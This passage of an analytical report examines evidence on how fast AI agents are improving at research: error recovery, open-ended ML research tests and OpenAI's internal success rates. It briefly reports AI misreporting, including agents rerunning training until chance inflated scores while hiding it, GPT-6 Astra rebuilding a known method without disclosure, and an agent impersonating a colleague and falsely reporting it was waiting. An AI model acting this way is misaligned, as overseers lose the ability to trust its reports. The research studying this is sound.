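Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons change by only 5 to 10 percent. METR attributes the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench. If Opus 4.5's horizon changes as little as most models' do, Opus 4.6's horizon is about a third longer than Opus 4.5's on the private tasks, compared with more than twice as long on the full suite.

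Much of the measured growth between these two models therefore came from research engineering with a clear score. A forecast for research without a clear score shouldn't assume growth this fast.

However, Opus 4.6 also improved on two tasks with less direct feedback. In the scaling-law task, the agent has to predict the result of a training run that exceeds its compute budget. In symbolic regression, the only clues about the hidden function take a lot of resources to get. These are only two tasks, and a program scores both, so companies can train on similar ones. But they are evidence that agents can learn to cope with sparse feedback during a task, at least when training can reward the final answer.

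### Repeated mistakes and unchecked answers

Recovery means noticing a mistake, finding its cause, repairing the damage and still completing the task. Long projects depend on it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how far an agent would get without it, using a constant failure rate like that of Ord's first model, but for each step:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

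Here p is the chance of getting a step right, and H is the number of steps the agent can complete with probability s. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, that number rises to 693, so a small gain in per-step accuracy can make the horizon ten times as long. But even the more accurate agent would probably have to recover from a mistake to complete a project of several thousand steps.

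Kwa and colleagues looked at how agents failed by reading samples of unsuccessful runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, and choosing one main cause for each:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating a failed action | 12 | 2 |
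| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeated failed actions, such as rerunning the same broken command, fell from 39 percent of failures to 6 percent. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo put a misplaced backslash into a program and could not fix it. In a similar task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made several bad edits to a file, but then rewrote the whole file.

Failures from stopping too early rose from 8 to 16. These include runs in which the agent submitted an answer without checking it, often before looking at all the relevant code. The increase doesn't show that o1 was more likely to give up on any given task, because o1 solved more of the easy tasks and its failures came from harder ones. But stopping early is particularly bad in research because an unchecked conclusion can look like a finished result, which makes it harder to spot in a log than a command that fails ten times.

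### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's past mistakes make it more likely to make new ones. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. In each turn, the model had to look up a word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But even the best model in the main test had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

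Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories in which a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were less affected by the length of the history, but not by the errors in it. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of these errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another one.

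Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Since leading agents now reason before they act, this simple kind of self-conditioning probably matters much less than it did.

Unlike a mistake in a sum, which remains only in the history, an agent's mistake can also damage a dataset or put a false assumption into a plan, and later steps then build on it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of failures in long tasks, calls this "history error accumulation" and warns that the final output can be internally consistent but wrong.

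Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the runs with labels for every step, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This doesn't prove that one error caused the next, because a difficult part of a task can also produce several errors in a row.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence about cause in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped planning tasks partway through, after an agent had saved a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They changed only the record of what had happened, not the saved work. When a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the new agent got 66 percent of the next few entries right, compared with 51 percent when the note had no useful information. Changing the record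 to falsely show that the first agent had saved the correct value lowered the share from 50 to 44 percent.

A clean history thus helped in the adding task, where the errors were only in the history, but hurt when the error remained in the work. In long projects, agents often have to shorten their histories or hand work over to other agents, and a summary that leaves out an unrepaired mistake can make it harder to recover. Such mistakes are common. In the set of runs that Pakhomov and colleagues used for their starting points, 37 percent of those the agent declared finished still contained a wrong value it had saved.

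### Noticing a mistake and acting on it

Agents tend to make serious mistakes well before they notice anything is wrong. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive mistake typically came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. By then, most of the runs were already beyond recovery, judging by what the agents went on to do.

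In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent didn't check which folder it was in. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and got its first error at step 23. Unchecked assumptions like this were the most common cause of failure, at 31 percent. In 58 percent of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, while a lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 33 percent.

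Agents recovered from at least one error in 71 percent of the 610 successful runs in the same study. If we count every failed run as containing an error, agents recovered in about 27 percent of the runs in which they made one. Rahman and colleagues found a similar rate of 30.5 percent, and in 38.5 percent of runs the agent never noticed its first mistake. Both studies relied mainly on the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench, so we can't tell from them how often agents recover in other kinds of work.

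Zhao and colleagues argue that acting on an error signal matters more than receiving one. Signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92 percent of the successful runs and 37 percent of the failed ones. This comparison is somewhat biased against the failed runs because it counts only responses made while recovery was still possible, and in a typical failed run that period ended before the first visible signal.

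The amount of feedback also affects whether agents recover from errors. Rahman and colleagues found that software engineering agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because they kept getting signs from the environment that something was wrong. On general computer tasks, agents were better at noticing errors but got less useful feedback and stayed stuck. This is a reason to expect less recovery in research, where feedback is sparse. But only 102 of the study's runs were scientific, and those came from bioinformatics data analysis, so we can't tell from it how large the difference is.

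Unclear goals also make mistakes harder to notice. Zhao and colleagues had another AI model read unfinished runs and judge whether they were already beyond recovery. It identified 18 percent of the unrecoverable runs when it knew only the task's name, and 29 percent when it also had the main requirements. Researchers may not be able to give such a monitor a full list of requirements for their project.

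Agents don't always correct a mistake, even when they have clear evidence of it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

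Wang and colleagues also describe a run from another dataset in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

These results look worse than agents' overall record because the sample contains only failed runs, which excludes any run where an agent repaired a mistake and went on to succeed. An AI model also did the labelling, and Wang and colleagues report no human check of its labels. Still, the study found that going back to an earlier step would have fixed the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again even after going back.

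Agents have almost certainly become better at recovering from errors on tasks with good feedback. They can now complete tasks that take a person a week, and most successful runs on even much shorter tasks include mistakes. But none of these studies measures recovery across several generations of models on the same tasks, and the models in Zhao and colleagues' study date from 2025.

The remaining mistakes could also become harder to fix. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they struggle to find without outside feedback. If so, agents would keep improving on tasks where a failed test exposes the error, but improve more slowly on research that lacks such feedback.

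But training can make models better at finding errors. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models, and none located the first mistake in more than a third of long runs. They then trained a much smaller model, Scout, for the same task, and it outperformed all six. Using Scout to choose among several attempts raised an agent's success rate from 82 to 90 percent on Terminal-Bench, and from 50 to 53 percent on the bioinformatics tasks, a field in which Scout had no training.

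## Experiments on open-ended machine learning research

In 2026, several groups tested AI agents on research problems with no known path to a solution. The agents did well when they only had to choose which experiments to run to raise a score, but badly when they had to write a publishable paper or invent a new training method. Most of these tests cover one or two models, so they measure how good agents are at research but not how fast agents are improving.

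### Answering an unpublished research question

One way to test an agent on real research is to give it a question that researchers have just finished working on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took a central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. An agent spent six days on each question and wrote its own paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as they would a conference submission.

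One question was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a general-purpose model for tables has shifted away from the expected data.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had full access to a computer and the web, credits for graphics chips (GPUs), and $3,000 to spend on using the model. They could delegate work to subagents and ask AI tools to review their drafts. They originally had five days, but Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth after the agents submitted papers that their own AI reviewer had rated a weak reject.

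The graders gave the personas paper 2 points out of 6, a reject, and the other paper 1 point, a strong reject. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing very hard to follow. But they thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The personas paper also had one potentially interesting result. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

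The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, including repeated crashes on rented machines. In a survey before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

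The agents' biggest mistake was to give up on promising ideas too early. The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly based on small experiments with artificial data. It then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

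The AI reviews found many of the same faults as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The agents could recover from a crashed machine or a faulty statistic, but neither ever dropped a failing plan and started again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, in case the software they had used before had limited Opus 4.8's performance. The new agent used real data with a real shift, a clear improvement. But its experiments were also too small to support its conclusions, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas.

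Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to write a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs. They released the reviews and the logs of one run so that others can check.

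The comparison with people is also uneven, because the original authors had months and far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents didn't use what they had, and that the graders objected to the agents' judgment more than to the number of experiments. That is a good reply for these two papers, but it doesn't show what a skilled researcher could have done in six days.

The rejections are consistent with METR's trend. Suppose each question was a month's work, or 167 hours. With the slope parameter of 0.86 from earlier, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed on 23% of METR's 167-hour tasks, so if it tried two, it would fail both 60% of the time. Opus 4.8 is older than the models that reached a 40-hour horizon, so its chances were probably worse. The reasons for the rejections are more informative. The agents could do the engineering, which is most of what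 METR's suite tests, but they couldn't judge whether their evidence was good enough.

### Inventing a training method

Agents can also fail at research when they have a clear score to improve. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model and beat a strong existing method with it. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique, developed by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

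GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had been trained on the SDPO paper. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out improvements that broke the task's rules, Sol's share fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method made no real difference.

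Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both described their methods as new without properly crediting the work those methods were based on.

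In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, the agents gave up claims that would have been more appealing and honestly reported negative results. One likely reason for the difference is that Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score, while the others had to convince a reviewer. Either way, a company that delegates this kind of work has to pay for careful checking, so the agents must succeed more often for delegation to save time.

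By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. The task no longer required these models to invent anything, but they still didn't fully solve it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and dropped it after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even with the full text of the paper.

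This is compatible with the finding that agents can do all the engineering in a research project, because running an experiment without technical errors is easier than getting a new training method to work, which can take many adjustments. Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that does work because its first attempts failed. The agents that worked on the NeurIPS questions made much the same mistake with their own hypotheses.

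The test covers only one invention, and the standard is high because researchers publish the methods that worked, while many projects never produce one. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have achieved only a small part of SDPO's gain. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have put it at a further disadvantage but can't explain Sol's result.

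Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Their test can't measure how much better they are, because the newest models had been exposed to the answer beforehand.

### Judging research ideas

Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues gave models two judgment tasks, designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did badly on both.

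METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, but that is hard to interpret without knowing how often a METR researcher's own first idea would count as useful. Counting only useful designs also excludes near misses, so the count could stay at zero through several generations of progress as models' designs went from hopeless to almost useful.

Sayash Kapoor, a co-lead author of the study of NeurIPS questions, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

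*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment on a smaller scale by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly confident. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than guessing, which would give 50 percent.

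*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. It covers four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research. The proposals matched the papers much less well than the papers matched one another. Agents were better at finding the directions researchers were working on than at turning them into the specific approaches researchers used.

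The two agents that worked on the NeurIPS questions had a similar problem. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they chose poor data and experiments to test them. However, both *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* measure agreement with people, so a model would get no credit for a brilliant idea that nobody else was pursuing but would score well by copying what was popular in the field.

### Choosing experiments

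By contrast, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model did better than human experts at choosing experiments and learning from the results.

*TasteVal* has eight tasks, such as selecting training data, training a language model, and making a model resist prompts designed to make it misbehave. The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The researcher then decides what to try next. It has 120 hours in total and 40 hours on one H100, a powerful GPU.

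Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. The experts had the same budgets and the same coding agent as the models, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A few of the experts (at least two) attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

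The main measure is how efficiently a model uses computing power:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. When two attempts end with different scores, the comparison uses the lower one. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and averaged the results.

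Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven hardly changed the result. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because the expert's time is expensive. If anything, the comparison understates what a company could get from the model for the same money.

Still, the experts were better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest ones started by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, and seldom stopped an experiment because the idea looked bad.

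### Why TasteVal's result is so different

The difference comes mostly from the tasks rather than the models. Opus 4.8 failed on both NeurIPS questions but had a multiplier of 0.84 on *TasteVal* (interval 0.45 to 1.78), close to the level of the best expert.

The separate coding agent doesn't explain much either. When Opus 4.8 did both the research and the coding as a single agent, its multiplier was 0.80, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.84 it got with the separate coding agent. Using a separate coding agent helps older models more, because it is much better at programming than they are. *TasteVal* therefore probably understates how much models have improved at doing whole research projects.

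The scoring made a bigger difference. Each task came with a problem that somebody had already judged worth solving and a reliable measure of progress. Scoring a solution typically took less than ten minutes, and the score the researcher saw was a good guide to the hidden final score, so an agent could quickly tell whether an idea had worked. The agents with the NeurIPS questions had to decide what would count as evidence, and they did this badly. With such a reliable score, a model also loses little by failing to check whether an improvement is real, but in a research paper that failure can invalidate the main result.

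The tasks didn't require much originality. An AI model classified 540 of the solutions that models had chosen to submit. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined existing parts, and some substantially changed an existing part, but none contained a newly invented part. None of the experts' solutions did either. Of these, 20 percent followed a recipe, 72 percent combined existing parts, and 8 percent substantially changed one. *TasteVal* therefore shows that a model can do better than experts on these tasks without inventing anything, but it doesn't show that experts are more inventive than models.

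Much of the work was still open-ended. The researcher had to choose from many possible experiments, divide a limited budget among them and learn from the ones that failed. Guides to similar problems weren't enough to get a high score, and the best possible score was far above what the experts reached.

| Source | What the test fixed | What it left to the model | Best result | Models compared over time |
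|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | The question | Approach, data, experiments and conclusions | 2 points out of 6 | No |
| Owen and Bye | The goal and the score | The method and experiments | 15% of the human method's gain | No |
| Newsroom America, on METR | The kind of product | What to evaluate and how | No useful designs | No |
| Baig and colleagues | Two proposals | The choice between them | 60% agreement, against 77% for people | No |
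| *IdeaTaste* | The field | Direction and approach | Well short of human researchers | Planned |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The problem, the score and the coding agent | Experiments and conclusions | 2.3 times an expert's efficiency | Yes |

### Evidence about the rate of improvement

*TasteVal* is the only test in the table that evaluates many models on the same tasks. It covers 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that newer models can't have seen them.

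Until December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). This is close to the 3.6-month doubling time of METR's horizon, although the multiplier measures efficiency and the horizon measures the length of tasks.

The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each model's final solution on a scale where a simple starting solution gets 0 and the expert's gets 1, regardless of how much computing power the model used. These scores doubled every 14.6 months (interval 8.4 to 29.8), with no significant acceleration. If both trends continued for another 15 months, models would become 32 times as efficient, but their solutions would be only about twice as good.

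The two trends can differ this much because progress on a task usually slows. Suppose an expert makes most of their progress in the first 20 hours and improves only slightly in the next 20. A model that ends up only slightly better than the expert may have passed the expert's final score halfway through its run, which doubles its compute multiplier.

Which trend matters more depends on what limits research. Greater efficiency helps a great deal if a company has plenty of good problems but too few chips. If it needs a solution that nobody has found yet, the quality of the final result is a better guide, and that quality shows no sign of the recent acceleration.

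Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a small test that bears directly on whether messiness slows improvement. They made harder versions of four tasks by hiding the data used to check progress and the scoring method, but not the fact that a score existed.

| Model | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without the score | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |

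Hiding the score cut both models' efficiency by a little more than half. If efficiency doubles every three months, that loss is equivalent to a delay of three to four months. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score and 9.5 times as efficient without it, so there is no sign that models improve more slowly when the score is hidden.

Opus 5.0 was also better at compensating for the missing score. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly made them from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the final score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its prediction of the hidden data.

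These results weakly support the premise that messiness only delays progress. With four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and for Opus 5.0 the share remaining could be anywhere from 19 to 104 percent. Hiding the score also added only one of the many kinds of mess in a real research project. The problem was still clear, and a program still scored the final solution. The experts could see the score as they worked, so the models' disadvantage against experts who couldn't would probably be smaller than these figures suggest.

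In other parts of *TasteVal*, newer agents do better at some of the skills that agents lacked in the NeurIPS test. After 30 GPU-hours, 21 percent of GPT-5's runs still improved their solution, compared with 43 percent of Fable 5.1's. Models before GPT-5.6 Sol almost never changed an existing method substantially, while newer ones sometimes do.

Models are also getting better at predicting experiment results, which lets researchers skip experiments that aren't worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Compared with simply guessing that each experiment will score the same as the previous one, the best models have removed about half of the avoidable error. At the current rate, models would remove 90 percent of it in October 2030, which is slow compared with a three-month doubling time.

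METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also compared two models. People had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. But the speed of a script is easy to measure, so this shows improvement on a task with a clear score.

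The same limit applies to evidence that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, which could provide the missing evidence about open-ended research. But one of their two original papers is now public, so future models may have been trained on it. Each generation of models will therefore need new questions, and differences in difficulty could be mistaken for progress or hide it. Reliably detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 10 to 30 percent would take about 60 papers per generation, each graded by authors willing to spend days on the review. Comparing average grades would take fewer papers, but almost certainly more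 than two.

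## Success rates on real research tasks inside AI companies

AI companies can also check how often agents finish the work their own researchers assign. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, twice the share in March. That puts their 50% horizon on this work at about two hours, compared with the roughly 40 hours METR measured on its own tasks in November. A gap this large would delay a forecast by more than a year, but the published figures are too coarse to show whether the gap is growing.

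### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI has published two reports with the same main title on how agents are changing its research. The September one, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has the subtitle *The view inside OpenAI* and describes the method. The November one, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has the subtitle *The jagged frontier* and gives newer success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

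| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks are whatever members of OpenAI's research organization asked coding agents to do for their work, whereas METR's suite is a fixed set. OpenAI calls anyone in that organization a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so many of the tasks may be ordinary engineering.

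For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the tasks by outcome and by how long each would have taken a person. These times are estimates, not human baselines. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and dropped any point on its chart that came from fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November comparison, so we can't combine the success rates from the two reports into one trend.

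Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make agents look better than they are. If a quarter of the tasks had uncertain outcomes and the agents succeeded on a fifth of those, a measured success rate of 46 percent would mean a true rate of about 40 percent. The remaining tasks also probably have clear results, such as a program that runs or a crash that stops, so even records of real work may contain too little of the research that is hardest to judge.

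### Monitoring, coding and ideas

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the coding tasks as complex inference coding.

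Longer tasks may explain some of this difference. With the slope parameter of 0.86 used earlier, a success rate would fall from 79 to 25 percent if tasks became 17 times as long. But inference code doesn't fit well with the idea that agents do well wherever a program can check the result. A program can test the code's correctness and speed, yet agents fail three times in four. This may be because the code has to work within a large private system and agents lack the context that its maintainers have, but the success rates alone can't confirm that.

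Little of the agents' work involves deciding what research to do. Epoch AI divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and OpenAI used this scheme to sort the text that agents produced. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text. The success rates therefore mostly measure how well agents carry out research that a person has already planned.

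Agents seem to be especially good at fixing broken research infrastructure. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead. This fits the evidence that agents recover well from errors when they keep getting feedback from the environment.

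Researchers interviewed for the November report were less impressed with agents' judgment. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they complained of "AI slop" and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are a few people's impressions, but they are some of the only evidence from inside a company that agents now contribute to ideas as well as engineering.

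### A time horizon from two success rates

The calculation below, which is not OpenAI's, estimates a rough time horizon from OpenAI's figures. It uses METR's curve, in which the odds of success are (h / t)^β, and treats all tasks in a band as equally long. That length is the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer.

In March, the odds of success were 0.30 (0.23 / 0.77) on the shorter tasks and 0.15 (0.13 / 0.87) on the longer ones. Doubling the task length halved the odds, so β was 1 and the 50% horizon was 0.30 × 2.8 hours, or about 51 minutes.

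In October, the odds of success were 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the task length cut them by only 37 percent. That makes β about 0.66 and the 50% horizon 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon hardly changed because the curve had become flatter.

| Calculation | Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate β for each month | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Separate β for each month | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
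| β fixed at 0.86 | 50% | 39 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.6 months |
| β fixed at 0.86 | 80% | 8 minutes | 30 minutes | 3.6 months |

The first two rows are very weak evidence. A curve with two parameters can pass exactly through any two points, so the fit can't show whether the curve has the right shape. The 80% horizon is even less reliable, because it extrapolates the curve to tasks a tenth as long as those in the nearest band.

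Small errors in the October success rates would greatly change the 80% horizon. If the rates were 49 and 32 percent instead of 46 and 35, the 80% horizon would be 42 minutes. If they were 43 and 38 percent, it would be 39 seconds. The 50% horizon would be 2.7 hours in the first case and 1.1 hours in the second, so that estimate is uncertain but still usable.

The last two rows assume that the curve was equally steep in both months, as in the version of METR's model that best predicted tasks left out of the fit. With this assumption, the model comes within two percentage points of all four success rates and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same as the latest figure for METR's own tasks. OpenAI's data could therefore mean either that agents' 80% horizon on real work has almost stalled or that it is growing as fast as their horizon on benchmarks. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes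 would help decide between the two.

The choice changes the forecast for month-long tasks by less than a year. A horizon of 2.2 hours that doubles every five months would reach a month of work (167 hours) in the spring of 2029, while a horizon of 2.5 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach it in the summer of 2028. Both dates are at least a year later than the summer of 2027, when METR's trend reaches a month on its own tasks. Both also assume that the growth seen in a single seven-month period continues.

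### OpenAI's automated research intern

Two months before it published these success rates, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It used "intern" to mean a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

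An agent that fails almost two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks will fail more often on tasks that take days. Extending the two October curves to a 24-hour task, or three working days, gives unassisted success rates of 17 and 13 percent. This is a long extrapolation, but the true rate is very unlikely to be above 35 percent unless longer tasks are for some reason easier.

The definition and the success rates are still compatible, mainly because the definition allows for human direction. In the six months before the September report, researchers had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. If that was still true in October, the 35 percent of tasks that agents completed alone would be less than half of all successes, and the total success rate, including tasks where researchers intervened, would be more than 70 percent. The definition also covers only well-defined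 tasks and doesn't include a success rate.

OpenAI's intern is therefore a weaker achievement than a 50% horizon of a few days would be. METR gives agents no help during a task, and counts a run as a failure if the agent gets stuck on something a colleague could clear up in a minute. Both standards are reasonable, but only METR's is relevant to whether agents can do research on their own. The unassisted rate can still understate how well an agent did, because a researcher may intervene after seeing an early result and deciding to ask for something different.

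An agent can save a researcher time even if it fails more than half the time. By the break-even rule from earlier, an agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time on a 2.8-hour task saves time if checking its work takes less than about 1.3 hours. For a 5.7-hour task and a 35 percent success rate, the limit is two hours. Many experiments and bug fixes take far less time to check.

Researchers' behavior fits this. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October, though EconoTimes notes that some of the increase may come from more expensive models. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep frontier agents. But spending measures demand for agents' help, which can grow quickly even if agents never finish a project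 alone.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam uses the companies' figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. At 80 percent success, benchmark predictions differ from OpenAI's internal data by a factor of 33 and from Google's by a factor of 41. Naam also compares the companies' figures with the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress, and gets ratios of 111 and 114.

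*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of the same name, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. METR, in contrast, concluded that AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic. The findings may differ because the two companies are at different stages.

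Naam's article also compares the companies' horizons with those implied by benchmarks. For the best models available on September 1, benchmarks imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That puts OpenAI's horizon at about 12 minutes, close to the 16 minutes from the two-band calculation above, and Google's at about 9 minutes. Because the two companies' results are so similar, the short horizon is less likely to be a quirk of OpenAI's classifier.

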